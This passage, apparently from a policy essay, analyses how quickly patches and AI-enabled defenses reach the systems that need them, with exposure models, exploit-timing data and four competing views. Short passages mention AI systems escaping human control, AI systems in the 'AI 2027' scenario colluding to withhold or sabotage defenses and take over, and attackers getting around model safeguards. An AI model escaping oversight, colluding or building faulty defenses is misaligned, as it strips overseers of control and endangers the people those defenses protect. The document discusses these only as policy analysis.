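where f(s) is the probability density of a patch appearing on day s, and the second part is the share of owners who install it in the t − s days that remain. The paper's printed equation combines two cumulative curves instead, which would eventually put the share above 100%. This seems to be only a printing error, because the corrected formula gives the results that Lohn and Jackson report. Exposure peaks at 41% of systems on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

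Those results cover only the roughly 22% of flaws that become public before a patch exists. For the other 78%, developers have a patch ready by the time the flaw becomes public, but owners still have to install it.

The table shows what happens at day 100 if one or more of the inputs change. The percentages follow from the published inputs.

| Change | Systems exposed at day 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
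| Instant patches | 31% |
| Instant exploits | 60% |
| Instant patches and exploits | 50% |
| Installation five times faster | 10% |
| Instant patches and exploits, and installation five times faster | 3% |

If patches and exploits are both instant, every unpatched system is exposed, so the exposed share is e^(−100/144), or 50%. If owners also install patches five times faster, the share falls to e^(−500/144), or 3%. Faster installation helps far more than perfect patch writing. In a companion brief, Lohn and Jackson suggest that tools for testing patches could give administrators the confidence to install them sooner.

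### What the model leaves out

Owners may install patches faster today than they did in the 2012 data. Verizon's latest median time to fully patch a known exploited flaw is 43 days. If the number of unpatched systems halves every 43 days, and patches and exploits are both available instantly, 20% of systems are still exposed at day 100. Installing patches five times faster would reduce that to 0.03%.

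The second figure is far too optimistic, because an exponential curve leaves out the long tail of cases that stay open. In Qualys' data, that tail was 9% of the 2025 cases, or roughly 47 million, and Abbasi says owners have no prospect of closing them soon with their current methods. Suppose owners can never patch 9% of systems, and patch the rest just fast enough to keep the median at 43 days.

| Installation | Exposed at day 100 | If owners install five times faster where they can |
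|---|---|---|
| Median of 100 days | 50% | 3% |
| Median of 43 days | 20% | 0.03% |
| Median of 43 days, 9% never patched | 23% | 9% |

At normal installation speed, the tail makes little difference by day 100. When installation is five times faster, the tail accounts for almost all the remaining exposure. The calculation is rough because Verizon's median and Qualys' 9% measure different things, but it shows why a tool that speeds up ordinary patching could greatly improve the median without helping a hospital scanner that nobody can update.

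### How fast attackers move now

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw.

| Period | Average days from patch to attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The figures up to 2023 come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*, and the later ones from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means the average attack came before the patch.

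News reports often misdescribe this measure. SC Media's headline applies the five-day average to zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, but the average also includes flaws first exploited afterward. AlgeriaTech says Mandiant's 2026 report found that attackers exploit 28.3% of all numbered flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. That figure can't be a share of all flaws, since Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts confirmed exploitation at 0.8% of disclosures in 2025. Google's own summary, Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), gives the −7 days but not the 28.3%.

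Patching can still protect owners when the average is −7 days. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, attackers exploited 97 before a patch existed and 41 only afterward, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws 16 days before the patch and three flaws 14 days after it. The average is −7 days, but owners have two weeks to patch the other three before attacks begin.

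Patching also protects against attackers who arrive later. At least two groups exploited the 2025 SharePoint flaw before Microsoft released its patches, and three more began afterward, Help Net Security reports. But attacks that don't use a software flaw need other defenses. Mandiant traced 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 to exploits and 11% to phone calls in which an attacker tricked someone.

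AI doesn't explain most of this acceleration. According to Kutscher, Google doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The average had already fallen to five days in 2023, when AI models were much worse at writing exploits.

### How long a head start lasts

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, six months before Anthropic opened its access program for security professionals. The defenders' head start over attackers may have been shorter than six months. *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, a secondhand account from Developments Today, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber tests. An attacker who could get around GPT-5.5's safeguards would not have needed Mythos Preview.

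Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, offer another estimate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent ones performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At the current gap, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. That had probably not happened by July, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart, found the open model Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare.

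Four to seven months is long enough for some defenses and far too short for others.

| Defense | How long it took | Done in 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome updates, to 2012 | 15 days for half of machines, 246 for 90% | Mostly |
| Patches for known exploited flaws | Median of 43 or 87 days, depending on the study | Mostly, but not the tail |
| AI security tool for a US agency, with money, contract and certification ready | 4 months (worked example) | Yes |
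| The same tool with nothing ready | 52 months (worked example) | No |
| Patches in US health care | 491 days on average | No |
| Abbott's heart implant updates | About 25% of implants after two years | No |

Defenders also have to find the flaws and write the patches during the head start. Suppose maintainers use the full 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before it publishes a flaw. A head start of 120 days then leaves 30 days for installation, after which 61% of systems would still be unpatched on the curve with a 43-day median and a 9% tail. A head start of 210 days leaves 120 days for installation, after which 19% would be unpatched. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May still had no known patch in November, so installation hadn't begun for those flaws.

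Publishing a patch can immediately end defenders' head start on that flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a researcher who used GPT-4 to turn a patch into a working exploit. One of its two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions and the programs' records of code changes. Both models are far weaker than Mythos Preview. Restricting the best models therefore gives defenders more time to find flaws and write patches, but not necessarily more time to install them. Cloud hosts such as MongoDB are an exception, because they can patch their own servers before publishing the fix.

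Researchers draw at least four different conclusions from evidence like this.

### Lag leaves the slowest organizations exposed

Murphy and Stone argue that AI will hurt "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

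Many of these organizations have escaped attack because there were fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable targets. Suppose breaking into a dental practice takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time and brings in $2,000 on average. A rational criminal wouldn't attack it. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the same practice becomes a profitable target, even though its security hasn't changed.

Large companies can be slow to adopt defenses too. In March 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Intruders broke in through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had not finished automating its patching or making an accurate list of its equipment, both of which an earlier audit had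 recommended.

Murphy and Stone expect many such organizations to invest only after an attack. By then, security staff may be hard to hire because other organizations are looking for them too, and modernization can take years. Much of the harm also falls on customers whose data the attackers steal, rather than on the organization itself.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies a similar argument to AI systems that escape human control. He argues that even if well-behaved AI systems are just as capable as these, their owners may have to obey laws and get other people's permission before using them for defense, while a system that nobody controls has no such limits.

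The best reply is that small organizations don't have to defend themselves alone. A dental practice with hosted email and automatic browser updates gets many patches as quickly as a bank does. Murphy and Stone accept that these customers will benefit when their suppliers use AI to fix software. But suppliers' fixes don't help with custom-built programs or abandoned products, and the companies that most need to move to hosted services may be the least able to afford it.

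### Attackers have delays of their own

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new AI capability affects the world only after people build products around it and change how they work, which usually takes years. Criminals have to do some of this too, because they need reliable tools, a way to collect money and people who can deal with victims.

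Some evidence fits this view. Verizon found that attackers were already using AI widely, but mostly for familiar methods. Fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with one or no known earlier examples. An organization with good defenses against ordinary attacks would be ready for most of these AI-assisted attacks.

Defenders might gain from an arms race. Murphy and Stone summarize a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit if investment is low and defenders benefit if it is high. A fixed system has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can in principle find them all.

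Whether that happens soon depends on how quickly the flaws run out. Lohn and Jackson model the number found each week as C × t^(−α), where C is the initial rate, t is the number of weeks of searching and α measures how fast discoveries decline. For simple tools that feed a program random input, α is between 2 and 4, so they find nearly everything they can within months. For people who report flaws for a reward, α is about 0.4. With the paper's inputs, these people would find about 97 flaws in a program in the first year and 55 more in the second. If AI searches as inventively as people do, defenders will be installing new patches for a long time.

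Attackers also need fewer people to agree. One capable group can attack thousands of organizations, but each of them has to install its own defense. And criminals can reorganize quickly. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking into a network and handing access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself.

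### Lag is partly a policy choice

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't contain such capabilities forever and should use that time to strengthen defenses. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, makes a related case that the US government should remove barriers to using AI before it urgently needs the technology.

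Governments have shortened delays before. FedRAMP cleared its backlog in six months by moving staff to assessments, and CISA's deadlines, combined with scans, probably made agencies patch faster. Neither effort required a new invention. A similar policy for hospitals might pay for technicians to install patches and replace equipment that can't be patched.

Critics can reply that a buffer of 4 to 7 months is too short for governments to start from nothing. A US agency needs about two years to get new money through the regular budget. Agencies don't have to meet the deadlines in CISA's new patching order until December 7, eight months after Glasswing began.

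Governments have good reason to prepare earlier. A government that has already set aside money, signed contracts and chosen which systems to protect first can use most of a six-month buffer. But officials would have to spend money before an attack, when it is hardest to persuade anyone that the danger is real.

### AI could shorten the lag

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI improves extremely fast and, in one ending, takes over the world. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous destructive power while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He expects AI to improve those defenses too.

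AI could speed up installation as well as invention. Murphy and Stone think AI could keep an up-to-date list of a company's machines, which might have revealed the server that Equifax missed. If AI agents could then test and install patches safely, the fivefold speed-up in Lohn and Jackson's model would be plausible for ordinary office computers.

Buterin says his case gets stronger the longer AI takes to become very powerful. According to the forum post *shanzson ai 2027 timeline*, Kokotajlo agrees that a slower timeline could allow more defensive technology. If the timeline is very short, defenders might have designs for new defenses but no time to install them.

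In the *AI 2027* scenario, the most capable AI systems cooperate with one another, so they could withhold a defense or build a faulty one. Buterin's argument works better in a world with many competing systems, at least some of which people can trust.

A more general objection is that only part of the lag comes from work that AI can do. In the slow version of the agency purchase, the agency spent 25 of 52 months waiting for money. AI could write the budget request in a minute, but Congress would still vote on its own schedule. Similarly, AI can't replace a scanner when the hospital has no money for a new one, or decide for a patient whether to accept the risk of a pacemaker update.

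AI may also create work faster than it saves it. In 2025, Qualys customers patched 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw as exploited, 30% more than the year before. But Abbasi reports that these made up a smaller share of all cases, 12.1%, down from 16.6%, because the total grew much faster. If AI doubles the number of patches an office can install but triples the number it receives, the backlog will grow.

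### The facts in dispute

These conclusions overlap, and someone could accept parts of all four. The remaining disagreement is largely about facts:

- Will criminals attack many more small organizations once AI makes attacks cheap? Murphy and Stone expect a sharp rise. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how technology spreads suggests a slower one.
- How long will leading models stay ahead of models that attackers can use freely? Toner's proposal is much more useful with a gap of ten months than with one of four.
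- How much of the lag is labor? If most of it is searching, testing and paperwork, Buterin's optimism is easier to justify. If most of it is waiting for money, permission or new equipment, better AI will help less.
- Will organizations let AI change their systems without asking a person each time? Byrnes doubts that they will give AI enough freedom to keep up with a dangerous system.

The cases offer the most evidence on whether AI could speed adoption by reducing labor, and the answer varies by defense. Finding copies of Log4j was mostly labor that AI could have reduced, but the hepatitis B vaccine reached poor countries late largely because they lacked money. Buterin is therefore more likely to be right about software with an active vendor and competent staff, and Murphy and Stone are more likely to be right about the machines that are updated last.

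### Days, months or years

The table estimates how long AI-enabled defenses would take to reach half of the places that need them if institutions behave as they have in the past. Each estimate starts when the defense works, so it leaves out any time that AI saves in creating it.

| Likely lag | Defense | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Fixes and attack filters that a cloud host installs on its own systems | MongoDB's hosted service, filters for the React flaw |
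| Days to weeks | Patches that a vendor installs automatically on customers' machines | Chrome |
| One to three months | Patches that organizations install themselves | Known exploited flaws |
| Four months to over four years | AI security tools that government agencies buy | The two purchasing examples |
| One year to several | Fixes for medical devices and other safety-critical equipment | Abbott's implants, the 737 MAX |
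| Under a year in rich countries, several years in poor ones | Vaccines that AI helps design | COVID-19 vaccines |
| A decade or more | Security standards that work only when two groups adopt them, and replacements for the oldest government systems | DNSSEC, RPKI, the ten federal systems |

The estimates are least certain for defenses that don't exist yet. A national network that screens sewage for unknown pathogens could grow as quickly as the COVID-19 testing network did, if Congress paid for it and sequencing became cheap enough. Without that money, it could remain a set of pilot projects for much longer.

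An emergency could shorten several of these lags, as WannaCry did for patching in the NHS. But the worm had locked many NHS computers before patching sped up, and even in an emergency, institutions can't quickly get a new scanner or a trained technician.
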